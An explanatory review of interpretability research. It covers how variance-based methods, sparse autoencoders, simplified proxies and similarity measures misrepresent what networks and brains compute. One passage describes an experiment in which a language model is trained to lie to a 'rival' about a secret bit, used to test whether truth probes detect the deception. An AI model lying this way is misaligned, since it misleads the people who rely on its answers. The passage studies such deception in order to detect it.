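- Convolutional image networks learned colour first and shape last, and colour explained the most variance. In ResNets, which have extra connections that add a layer's input back to its output, shape explained the most, even though they also learned it last. Adding two irrelevant objects to each image, with only two possible labels per feature, shifted the ResNets back towards colour and texture.
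- Dropout, which silences random units during training, reversed the bias in some simple networks when the researchers combined it with Adam, a common training algorithm. The hard feature ended slightly ahead, but only once training had fully converged.

These exceptions make the bias hard to correct in a new system. A researcher can't assume that simple features are overstated and scale them down, because in some networks they are understated.

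The experiments used small networks and artificial data. Fel and colleagues, whose work Lampinen and colleagues discuss, studied ResNets trained on ordinary photographs. Those networks also tended to learn simple features earlier, but the simple features tended to matter more to their decisions. Variance and importance may therefore match more often in realistic networks than in experiments that make all features equally important.

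Architecture also affects whether a network learns a complex feature at all. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained simple layered networks and transformers on features similar to the sum modulo 2. The transformers coped better with noisy labels but had more trouble learning complex features, even with a lot of data. The two types of network also differed in size and training settings. Paren measured accuracy, which shows what the networks learned but not how much variance a learned feature explains.

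### Variance in large language models

The problem is more extreme in language models. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reduced the activity in the middle of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to its leading principal components. Keeping just 8 of 768 dimensions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. With 256 dimensions, which preserved about 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145.

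Salfati proposes that a direction's importance equals its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to changes along it. But Salfati also found that sensitivity was roughly the same in all directions, which would make importance roughly proportional to variance. The formula therefore doesn't explain the GPT-2 result.

A better explanation may be massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few units at a few positions in a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values can put up to 99.9% of a model's variance on the first principal component, with 97% in GPT-2. Other researchers they cite have linked massive activations to attention sinks, positions that receive a large share of the model's attention, and found that the values can be mostly independent of the input. Removing the weights that produce them can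 severely damage performance. The largest component therefore matters for the model's performance, but it may contain little information about the text's content.

This concentration distorts how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in language models. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and tries to reconstruct each activity vector from a small number of them. Researchers commonly judge it by variance explained. Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance. But only about 0.11% of the variance lay outside the first component, and the autoencoders failed to explain 33% of that remainder. This failure lowered the overall score by about 0.04 percentage points.

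Lampinen and colleagues predicted in 2024 that sparse autoencoders would neglect weak features, because training penalises squared errors and errors in strong signals add the most to that penalty. Two later papers support parts of this prediction. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a sparse autoencoder for the model Evo1. Learned features that became active had 2.9 times the median variance of those that never did, although some low-variance features also became active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised version of the method. If a behaviour always comes with a simple cue, such as the word "wait" in a passage of reasoning, the method recovers the cue and suppresses the more varied activity spread across many dimensions. The penalty for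 using many directions causes this suppression, so correcting for variance alone would not remove it.

The variance along a direction is still related to how a language model processes it. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how strongly different stages of a model amplified small changes along roughly 1,000 directions. Amplification was generally stronger along directions with more variance, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.88. But strong amplification at one stage doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the final answer, and even a high correlation allows for exceptions.

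None of these language-model experiments repeats the 2024 controlled comparison, but they show that a description of a large model's activity can explain most of the variance and still omit much of what the model depends on.

### Timing and direction in motor cortex

Neuroscientists have also found that the largest component of a recording can carry little information about what they set out to study. For *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing*, Kaufman, Seely and colleagues (2016) recorded from motor and premotor cortex while two monkeys reached for targets, often around virtual barriers. Most of the datasets included 27 combinations of target and barriers, and one included 108. Almost every neuron's activity differed between reaches, so a study of single neurons would have suggested that activity in the area mainly represented which movement to make.

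The researchers used a variant of PCA to find components that change over time but not with the type of reach, or the reverse. The largest component was nearly the same for every reach. Depending on the dataset, 89% to 98% of its variance was condition-invariant, meaning it depended on time alone. Together, the condition-invariant components made up 49–77% of the variance the method captured.

Ordinary PCA gave almost the same result, with its first component only 5 degrees, on average, from the largest condition-invariant one. The condition-invariant signal was also not just an artifact of the method. When the researchers replaced the recordings with random activity that fluctuated at the same speeds, no component was more than 18% condition-invariant in 1,000 attempts per dataset.

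The component changed suddenly about 150 milliseconds before the arm moved. On individual trials, the time of this change predicted the monkey's reaction time with a correlation of about 0.8, so the component contained precise information about when a reach would start. It contained almost no information about where the reach would go, and it did not follow the speed of the hand. The researchers found no comparable signal in the muscles.

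Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the signal may reflect the switch from preparing a movement to making it. They found a very similar component in artificial networks trained to produce the monkeys' muscle activity. In those networks, an input that was the same for every reach triggered the movement. This makes the explanation plausible for the brain, but the researchers did not manipulate the signal in the monkeys.

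Later recordings support the basic finding. *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex* reports components that were 97% and 98% condition-invariant in the motor cortex of two monkeys, and 95–96% in the supplementary motor area, another movement region. Muscle activity also contained components that were 86% and 91% condition-invariant, so the contrast between cortex and muscle was smaller than in the 2016 study. In mice, *Movement-specific signaling is differentially distributed across motor cortex layer 5* found that many single neurons in an output layer of motor cortex responded similarly during two opposite movements, whereas in monkeys the invariant signal was clear only across the population.

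In motor cortex, as in the network experiment, a researcher who looked only at the largest component would miss information that the system needs, because the monkey has to reach in the right direction as well as at the right time. But Lampinen and colleagues designed their task so that both features mattered equally, whereas nobody knows how to weigh timing against direction in the brain. The timing signal may need its large share of the variance if it has to trigger a change in activity across the whole population. There is also no evidence that timing dominates because it is simpler or because the monkeys learned it first. The recordings show that variance is a poor guide to which movement a monkey is making, but they cannot show that the timing signal is larger than its role requires.

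### Computing with encrypted activity

In principle, a system could use a feature that no ordinary analysis of its activity would reveal. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The result, once decrypted, is the same as if the calculation had been done on the original data.

One scheme they cite, by Marten van Dijk and colleagues, uses whole numbers. In its simplest form, the user chooses a secret odd number *p* and encrypts a bit *m*, which is 0 or 1, as *c* = *pq* + 2*s* + *m*, where *q* and *s* are random and *s* is small. To decrypt *c*, the user divides it by *p* and checks whether the remainder is even (0) or odd (1). With *p* = 101, a bit of 1 could become 101 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 714 or 101 × 4 + 2 × 5 + 1 = 415. Adding these gives 1,129, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided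 by 101. Since 18 is even, the sum decrypts to 0, which is correct because 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2. Multiplying them gives 296,310, which leaves a remainder of 77, so the product decrypts to 1, which is also correct.

A computer could therefore calculate the hard feature from the network experiment while handling only numbers like 714 and 415. A researcher who recorded those numbers without knowing *p* would struggle to decode the bits, especially with the enormous numbers that real schemes use. Neither a linear decoder nor PCA would find anything useful.

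There are good reasons to doubt that brains or trained networks work like this. Cryptographers designed these schemes to hide information, and ordinary training doesn't reward a network for doing so. The calculations are also too slow for many practical uses, which Lampinen and colleagues take as a hint that practical constraints push learned systems towards simpler formats. Noise would be another obstacle in brains, because changing 714 to 715 in the example turns the decrypted bit from 1 to 0, while a small change in the activity of the two-unit network leaves both features intact. In the trained networks, linear methods explained most of the variance and found directions that controlled the outputs, which would be very unlikely if the activity were encrypted.

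### Whether "bias" is the right word

Training rewards a network for correct outputs, not for giving each feature an equal share of the variance, so it is fair to ask what baseline the unequal shares are biased from. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection, and accept that the unequal shares arise from real differences between the features and have real consequences. One consequence is that flipping the hard feature takes a smaller change than flipping the easy one. The unequal shares also affected new classifiers that the researchers trained on a network's activity to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one.

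They are mainly concerned with what researchers conclude. If an analysis is supposed to list the features a system uses but returns mostly the simple or common ones, its results are biased, even if nothing is wrong with the representation. The same imbalance can distort scores that compare two systems' representations, and can make a simplified model fail on new inputs. This seems the most useful sense of "bias", because it identifies an error researchers can try to avoid.

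Whitening, which rescales activity so that every direction varies equally, would give A and B equal variance in the two-unit example, but it would also amplify noise and irrelevant activity. The network in the main experiment had 64 units in its last hidden layer and only two outputs, so at least 62 dimensions lay in the null space, where activity doesn't affect the outputs. Whitening would give each of these dimensions as much weight as the dimensions that did affect the outputs.

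Partial corrections can still help with particular tasks. Delisle and Tan cite work from 2025 in which whitening improved sparse autoencoders' results on some tests but worsened reconstruction. In their own experiment, they removed only the first principal component before training and added it back afterwards. This reduced the error in the rest of the activity by 33.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% for the other models they tested.

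The correction that closed the gap in the small networks would be much harder to apply elsewhere. It required control over the order of training and a complete list of the relevant inputs, and nobody has either for a brain. Interventions can confirm that a weak feature matters, but researchers have to find it first, often with methods that favour strong ones.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking which parts the known features explain. In their experiment, a researcher who had found only the easy feature could see that the network also answered a second question correctly, and would know to keep looking. This is much harder with an animal or a large language model, because no one has a full list of the questions it can answer.

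## Simplifying a system and testing the simplification on new inputs

A researcher who explains a network by its first two principal components, or by sorting its activity into a few clusters and describing each one, is explaining a simpler system that keeps only those components or clusters. This system is a proxy for the original, and it is faithful to the extent that it behaves as the original does. Lampinen warned at UniReps that a proxy can be faithful on familiar inputs but not on new ones.

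To test a proxy, researchers replace the network's activity with the simplified version, let the rest of the network run as usual, and compare the result with the original network's on the same inputs. Some inputs should resemble those used to derive the simplification, and others should be unlike them, or out of distribution. Researchers judge the proxy by how closely it matches the original's behaviour, not by whether its answers are correct, so a faithful proxy also reproduces the original's mistakes.

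### Simplified models of bracket matching

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran this test on small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained the networks on 200,000 sentences made only of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. After "([]{", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is "}", because the curly bracket is the most recent one still open. The researchers scored the networks on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets.

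A transformer finds the earlier bracket through attention. It computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position so far. The larger the dot product of a key with the query, the more information the network takes from that key's position. These networks had two layers, each with one attention head, a unit that performs this search. The first layer appeared to calculate the nesting depth at each position, and the second appeared to use the depth to find the most recent open bracket.

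The researchers simplified the second layer in three ways:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA, found the leading directions among the keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences. The proxy kept only the first few.
- Clustering sorted the same keys and queries into groups. The proxy replaced each key or query with the centre of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. This method needs no sample of activity.

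A sentence's structure is its order of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type, so "[]()" and "(){}" have the same structure. One test set had familiar structures with different bracket types, two had new structures, and one had deeper nesting than the training sentences. The original networks were perfect or nearly perfect on familiar and new structures and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

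The SVD proxy, with only 4 of the 32 dimensions, made almost exactly the same predictions as the original network on familiar structures. On new structures, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, although the original still answered almost perfectly. Clustering produced a similar gap. A researcher who trusted either proxy would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

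The proxies' errors suggest that they lost information about exact depth. When they erred, their attention tended to land on a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number. The leading dimensions clearly separated odd depths from even ones but blurred the exact depth, which matters more in complicated sentences. On the deeper test set, a proxy with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded.

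One-hot attention was faithful on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it had the opposite problem and made the network look slightly more accurate than it was. In some of those sentences, the original network gave the correct bracket the most attention but spread too much of the rest over other brackets, and one-hot attention removed this source of error.

The phrase "out of distribution" slightly understates the problem, because the proxies also diverged from the original model on ordinary new sentences from the training distribution. Friedman and colleagues mention in an appendix that almost every such sentence has an unseen structure, because so many structures are possible. Results on these sentences were nearly identical to those on the longer new structures. The proxies looked most faithful on a test set of short sentences with familiar structures. Length does not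 fully explain this, since a gap also appeared on short sentences with new structures.

### Code completion

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers, with four layers of four attention heads, to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time with SVD and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The prediction stayed the same consistently more often on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP or Go.

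The gap was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which a model can often predict from the nearby text. It was larger for closing brackets, and larger still for words that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seemed to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps copy what came next.

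Deeper nesting produced no visible gap in Java, unlike in the bracket language. Friedman and colleagues suggest that other clues in human-written code help to predict the type of bracket, so the model depends less on exact depth. A proxy seems most likely to fail when the answer requires one feature in a precise form and nothing else in the input can replace it. But the models were small, and the researchers never simplified a whole group of heads at once.

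### Features that do not vary in the sample

A simplification can go wrong because of the inputs researchers use to find it. Suppose a driving system has two units, and the car goes when the sum of their activities is positive. The first unit's activity is 1 at a green light and −1 at a red one. The second unit's activity is −3 when a pedestrian is in the road and 0 otherwise.

If a researcher records the system only on empty roads, the second unit never changes. The first principal component is then the first unit, and it explains 100% of the variance. A proxy that keeps only this component fixes the second unit at its average in the recording, which is 0.

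| Light | Pedestrian | Activity | Original | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No | (1, 0) | 1, go | 1, go |
| Red | No | (−1, 0) | −1, stop | −1, stop |
| Green | Yes | (1, −3) | −2, stop | 1, go |
| Red | Yes | (−1, −3) | −4, stop | −1, stop |

More tests on empty roads would never reveal the error, and recording some trials with pedestrians may not prevent it. If a pedestrian appeared in 1% of trials, and red and green lights were equally common, the second unit's variance would be about 0.09, against 1 for the first unit. A researcher who kept one component would still discard the pedestrian signal, because PCA keeps the directions with the most variance.

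Both causes may have contributed to the bracket results. Friedman and colleagues computed their directions from sentences nested at most 10 deep. Their plots suggest that the network used additional directions for deeper nesting, though they did not confirm this. This explanation fits the results on new structures less well, because the sample came from the training set and already contained a wide variety of structures. For the new structures, the proxies probably lost distinctions that were present in the sample but accounted for little of its variance.

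### How a task limits the activity that neuroscientists see

PCA often reduces a recording of a hundred neurons to a few dimensions. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) showed in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* that this may be because the task is simple, rather than because the brain area does something simple. They measured dimensionality with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal component. The ratio is 2 if two components share the variance equally and close to 1 if one component has almost all of it.

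Average activity during a task can explore only so many dimensions, because it changes smoothly. In one monkey, a reach lasted *T* = 600 milliseconds, and the activity took about *τ* = 126 milliseconds to change appreciably. Reaches in similar directions also produced similar activity, which changed appreciably only when the directions differed by about Δ = 1.82 radians, or 104 degrees. For reaches in all directions, Gao and colleagues proved that the dimensionality cannot exceed

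(2/π) × (*T*/*τ*) × (2π/Δ) = 4*T*/(*τ*Δ)

which is 10.5 for this monkey. The measured dimensionality was 7.1, from 109 neurons. A second monkey had a limit of 8.6 and a measured dimensionality of 4.6, from 42 neurons.

Recording more neurons would not raise these limits if the unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones. Even a recording of all 500 million or so neurons in the monkey's motor cortex would then stay below 10.5 dimensions in this task. Consistent with this, discarding up to two-thirds of the first monkey's neurons barely changed the dimensionality of parts of the data.

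Gao and colleagues conclude that activity in motor cortex is as complex as the task and the activity's own smoothness allow. This conclusion is somewhat strong, because the measured values were only 68% and 53% of the limits, so other constraints may also apply. The smoothness is also partly a property of the brain. But the result undermines the inference that a brain area is simple because its activity has few dimensions. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, now says that low dimensionality is probably to be expected from constrained laboratory tasks.

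According to the theory, if activity is spread across many neurons, the number that must be recorded to describe the population's activity accurately grows only with the logarithm of the task's complexity. A hundred neurons may therefore be enough for a simple reach, but recordings made during that reach cannot show what the population would do in a different task.

A subspace that captures one behaviour may therefore miss dimensions that another behaviour needs. The map from motor cortex to muscles that Kaufman's team used may have the same limitation, because they fitted it during movement and then applied it to the waiting period. Directions along which neural activity varied only while the monkey waited could not have influenced the fit.

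Simple stimuli can hide a neuron's function too. Friedman and colleagues give the example of retina research, which relied on bars and grids for many years. Researchers later used more natural scenes and found neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Analyzing responses to a stationary grid could not have revealed this selectivity.

### Decoders on new inputs

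Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that the variation researchers observe limits what they can identify, as it did in an experiment in which every red apple was ripe.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to recognise true statements failed when the statements were changed in simple ways, such as by negation. The probes may have learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data.

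Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a case where the cause is clear. A language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival asks about it. Training rewards the model for telling the ally the truth and the rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the task calls for, so a probe trained on those trials could be tracking either one. On rival trials, the true bit and the called-for answer are always opposites.

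Jayabahu scored the probes on how well they ranked trials with a bit of 1 above trials with a bit of 0 (chance is 0.5). In a version of Gemma 2 9B that always lied to the rival, probes trained on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activity, so the information about the bit was still there despite the first probes' low score. The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, which may have helped, and they might have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt.

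Good results on familiar kinds of trials were not enough to tell which probe to trust. In another model, Llama 3.1 8B, two probes both scored perfectly on new ally trials, but on the same set of rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Some truth probes do generalise well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. Models may have some directions that correlate with truth across many domains and others that do so in only one. A probe's success would then depend on which domains its training and test data came from.

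### Sparse autoencoder features on new inputs

Probes on sparse autoencoder features often did worse than ordinary linear probes on the model's activity when *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared them on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples. Some test sets were in another language, for instance, and one replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The autoencoder features might have been expected to generalise better, because the autoencoder finds them without labels for any particular task.

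Irrelevant features caused part of the problem. In the probe for detecting the phrase "living room", for example, one of the eight features responded to scientific equipment. Keeping only the feature with the most relevant description raised the score by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on a logic task, where 1 is a perfect score.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Partly as a result, the team deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

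However, linear probes are not reliably better than sparse autoencoder features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features of Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. On the dataset they used for the search, the best features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. Across four other datasets, the accuracy of both varied widely. The features did badly on a set of yes/no questions, and the linear probe did badly on questions about celebrities. Other features worked on these datasets, but the search had not selected them.

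New combinations of familiar concepts also cause failures. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, created artificial activity from known concepts and held some combinations out of training. For example, an autoencoder might train on examples that combine concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on the new combinations, mainly because many of the directions they had learned were wrong. A slower method that solved for the active concepts afresh on each input did not solve the problem when it used the learned directions, but it was almost perfect when it used the correct ones. This shows that the problem is solvable in principle, but nobody knows the correct directions in a real language model.

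Results for images are more favourable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that autoencoder features generalised better to new kinds of images than the models' original activity did.

### Replacement networks

Researchers also use learned proxies to trace how a language model arrives at an answer. A transcoder, for example, learns to imitate part of a layer using features that are easier to label than the original units. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an account built this way explains the proxy, and explains the original model only if the proxy is faithful to it. Matching outputs don't guarantee faithfulness, because different mechanisms can give the same outputs on every test.

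Some common scores don't compare the simplified model's outputs with the original's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (how closely a transcoder matches the part it imitates) from replacement (how closely the whole model's predictions match the original's once the substitutes are in place). Transcoders reconstructed activity better than some proxies made from the model's own units, but they changed the model's predictions substantially more than any of those proxies did.

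Small changes in wording can also change which features are active. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder, overlap averaged 0.37 across layers, or about 11 shared features out of 20. For a GPT-2 transcoder, it averaged 0.79, or about 18 out of 20.

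GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction after 21% of these single-word replacements, and a faithful proxy should reflect that, so a change in the features is not necessarily a fault in the proxy. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the gap between proxy and model directly. For one autoencoder, a special training method reduced their upper bound on this gap by about 90%, but they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features when words were replaced with synonyms. They attribute this mostly to the fragility of GPT-2.

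### Circuits on variants of a task

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. To test one, researchers disable everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used the score

(*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(empty))

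where *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to an incorrect one. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with the whole circuit disabled.

In one task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. Rai and colleagues used questions about the first object to find a circuit in Qwen 2.5 7B. The circuit scored 0.93 on new questions about the first object, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Across four tasks and three models, they made 136 comparisons between two variants of the same task. In 43 comparisons, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. Circuits for completing a repeated sequence always worked on both variants, so whether a circuit works on other variants depends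 on the task.

Adding more varied examples makes a circuit more general, but it can hide that the model uses several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using a mixture of addition problems and box questions. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and one found for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was faithful to both tasks because it combined parts of two mechanisms.

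*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports a more positive result. Disabling a circuit for finding answers in a passage reduced accuracy on three other question-answering datasets more than disabling a random circuit did. This test is less demanding because it shows only that the circuit matters on new data, not that it can do the task without the rest of the model.

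Knowing what a feature does in the computation may help to predict when a model will fail. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether language models would answer correctly in tasks such as manipulating symbols and recalling facts. On unfamiliar inputs, predictions based on features with a known causal role were more accurate than predictions based on features chosen without regard to cause. An incomplete account of a mechanism can therefore be useful on new inputs, as long as the model still uses that mechanism.

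## Comparing representations between systems

A simplified proxy is derived from the system it imitates, but researchers also compare systems that developed separately, such as a monkey's brain and an image-recognition network. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasons. Neuroscientists compare people with monkeys to learn whether a brain region uses the same code in both species, and compare networks with brain recordings to learn which network best models perception. Machine-learning researchers train small, efficient networks to resemble larger ones. In the UniReps talk *Why should we care if humans and machines have similar representations?*, Tom Griffiths added that a closer match with people can help machines learn faster and that a mismatch can be hazardous.

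Lampinen warned at the same workshop that two systems with similar representations may still compute in different ways.

### Three ways to measure similarity

Two systems usually have different numbers of units, and no unit in one has an obvious counterpart in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets around this by comparing distances between stimuli within each system. Suppose researchers show three systems a cat, a dog and a car. System A has two units, with activities of (1, 1) for the cat, (1, 4) for the dog and (5, 1) for the car. System B has one unit, with activities of 2, 1 and 4. System C also has one unit, with activities of 1, 4 and 3. The researchers first calculate the distance between each pair of stimuli in each system:

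| Pair | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cat and car | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Each column contains the entries of a representational dissimilarity matrix. The RSA score is the correlation between two columns, which is 1 for A and B and −1 for A and C. Two systems can have a perfect score even if their activity has different shapes, as with A, whose three points form a triangle, and B, whose points lie on a line. A real study needs many more stimuli; 100 stimuli give 4,950 distances.

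Researchers can also use regression to predict each unit in one system from a weighted sum of the units in the other, then measure the variance explained on held-out stimuli. The result depends on which system is used to predict the other. System A's two units can reproduce System B's activity, but System B's single unit cannot reproduce the triangle formed by System A's responses. A system that represents many things may therefore predict a simpler system well even if the two systems use that information differently.

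Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. Researchers subtract each unit's average activity, then take the dot product of the activity vectors for every pair of stimuli. If *Aᵢⱼ* and *Bᵢⱼ* are the results for stimuli *i* and *j* in the two systems, then

CKA = Σ*AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ* / √(Σ*Aᵢⱼ*² × Σ*Bᵢⱼ*²)

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 if rotating, reflecting and rescaling one system's activity would turn it into the other's. Systems A and B have a CKA of 0.96, while A and C have a CKA of 0.28. The choice of similarity measure can change the result considerably.

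### Networks that look alike and networks that don't

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) examined what RSA reveals about computation by applying it to networks whose tasks they controlled. Some networks learned to predict a label that always matched an easy feature. Others learned to predict a label for which the only useful feature was a hard one, the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs. A third group learned to output both features. The third group's representations closely resembled those of networks trained on only the easy feature. Networks trained on the hard feature were much less similar to one another than networks trained on the easy feature were.

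The easy feature tends to explain more of the variance, so it has more influence on the distances. But XOR causes a further problem, because one network might compute it with the "either" and "both" units from the earlier example and another with the "only X" and "only Y" units. Some inputs that produce identical activity in one of these networks are far apart in the other. Both networks compute XOR perfectly, but the correlation between their distances across all six pairs of inputs is −0.79. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that large networks usually contain some units of each kind, which would explain why their scores are low but still positive.

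Scores for image networks were also hard to interpret without a baseline. Two networks trained to classify texture had an average score of 0.408, compared with 0.624 for two trained on shape. Two untrained networks scored 0.619. Networks trained on one task were more similar to untrained networks than to networks trained on another task.

Lampinen and colleagues later compared networks that each computed two features. Under RSA, two networks that both computed sums modulo 2 were less similar to each other than each was to a network that computed only simple linear features. A researcher using RSA to choose the best model of one of the modulo 2 networks would therefore have picked the linear network, which couldn't do the same task. Results were similar with cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance, and with CKA in the 2020 experiments, so switching to another standard measure may not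 help.

These studies compared networks trained on different features. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) instead trained small transformers of different sizes, from different random starting points, on the same artificial language. Their UniReps paper, *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, reports that models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions, and that the results depended on which representation they compared.

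### High scores for different reasons

Two systems can also get a high similarity score while relying on completely different properties of the stimuli. A system that encoded only shininess would place a glossy balloon near a light bulb and far from a dog, and so would a system that encoded only shape. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) calls this a mimic effect.

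The researchers demonstrated this with networks that sorted photographs into ten categories. One network learned from ordinary photographs. For another, they added a single pixel to every photograph, in a position that indicated the category. This network relied on the pixel so heavily that its accuracy fell to about chance without it. The researchers had arranged the ten positions so that categories far apart in the first network's activity also had pixels far apart in the image. On photographs with the pixel, the similarity score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the distances between categories in the first network's activity.

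In a repeat of the experiment with recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, networks that relied entirely on a small patch in each image matched the recordings as well as networks trained on ordinary images did.

The researchers needed to know the target distances to choose the positions, so these experiments show that a mimic effect is possible but don't measure how often it happens. Milder versions could still be common in natural images. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane, so systems that use different properties might still agree on many distances. Changing the stimuli can expose the difference. Every network that had learned to rely on the added pixels had low scores without them.

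### When the function determines the representation

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much a network's hidden activity can vary without changing its output, for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. The first weights, *W*₁, turn an input *x* into hidden activity *h* = *W*₁*x*, and the second, *W*₂, turn that activity into the output *W*₂*h*. For a given input, the output therefore depends only on the product *W*₂*W*₁.

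In a two-layer linear network with hidden activity *h* = *W*₁*x* and output *W*₂*h*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, where *Q* is any invertible matrix, changes the hidden activity from *h* to *Qh*. The output stays the same because *W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁ = *W*₂*W*₁. If *Q* only rotates the activity, the distances between activity patterns stay the same and representational similarity analysis (RSA) detects no difference. If *Q* doubles one unit's activity and *Q*⁻¹ halves its outgoing weights, the distances change. Changing only *W*₂ leaves the hidden activity the same but changes the network's function.

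A network's hidden representation can vary greatly without changing the function it computes. For a network that learned where items belong in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged its hidden activity in the shape of an elephant without affecting its answers. When they compared networks by regression, the scores depended mainly on how constrained each network's representation was, rather than on whether the two networks computed the same function.

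Under some conditions, however, the training data fully determine the similarities between stimuli. One condition is that the network minimises the sum of its squared hidden activities and squared outgoing weights. This makes it as robust as possible to random errors in its weights, which rules out most of the possible solutions. For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit must turn an input of 1 into an output of 4. It could use weights of 1 and 4, or 2 and 2. If each weight has a small random error with variance σ², the expected squared error in the output is about (1² + 4²)σ² = 17σ² for the first pair but only (2² + 2²)σ² = 8σ² for the second.

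Robustness to input noise and good performance on new data do not make the representational similarities unique. Minimising the weights alone also makes them unique, but they generally differ from the similarities obtained by minimising activity and outgoing weights. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore still get an imperfect RSA score if they satisfy different conditions.

The proofs apply only to linear networks, but simulations gave similar results for a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits. The researchers rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its classification of any training image. Most of the changes they tried that exactly preserved a network's function also made the network more sensitive to errors in its weights.

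The derivation covers every solution, including those that training is unlikely to find. Ordinary training may favour solutions with small weights, in which case real networks would have much less freedom than the elephant examples suggest.

### Why systems often converge

Trained systems often resemble one another. Saxe's talk at UniReps, *When representations align*, gave the example of vision transformers, which match human neural responses to natural images about as well as convolutional networks do. Saxe presented a theory that ignores architectural details and assumes only that smooth functions map input to hidden activity and hidden activity to output. The theory described some aspects of how representations develop during training in a range of deep networks, which suggests that sufficiently flexible networks learn in similar ways whatever their design.

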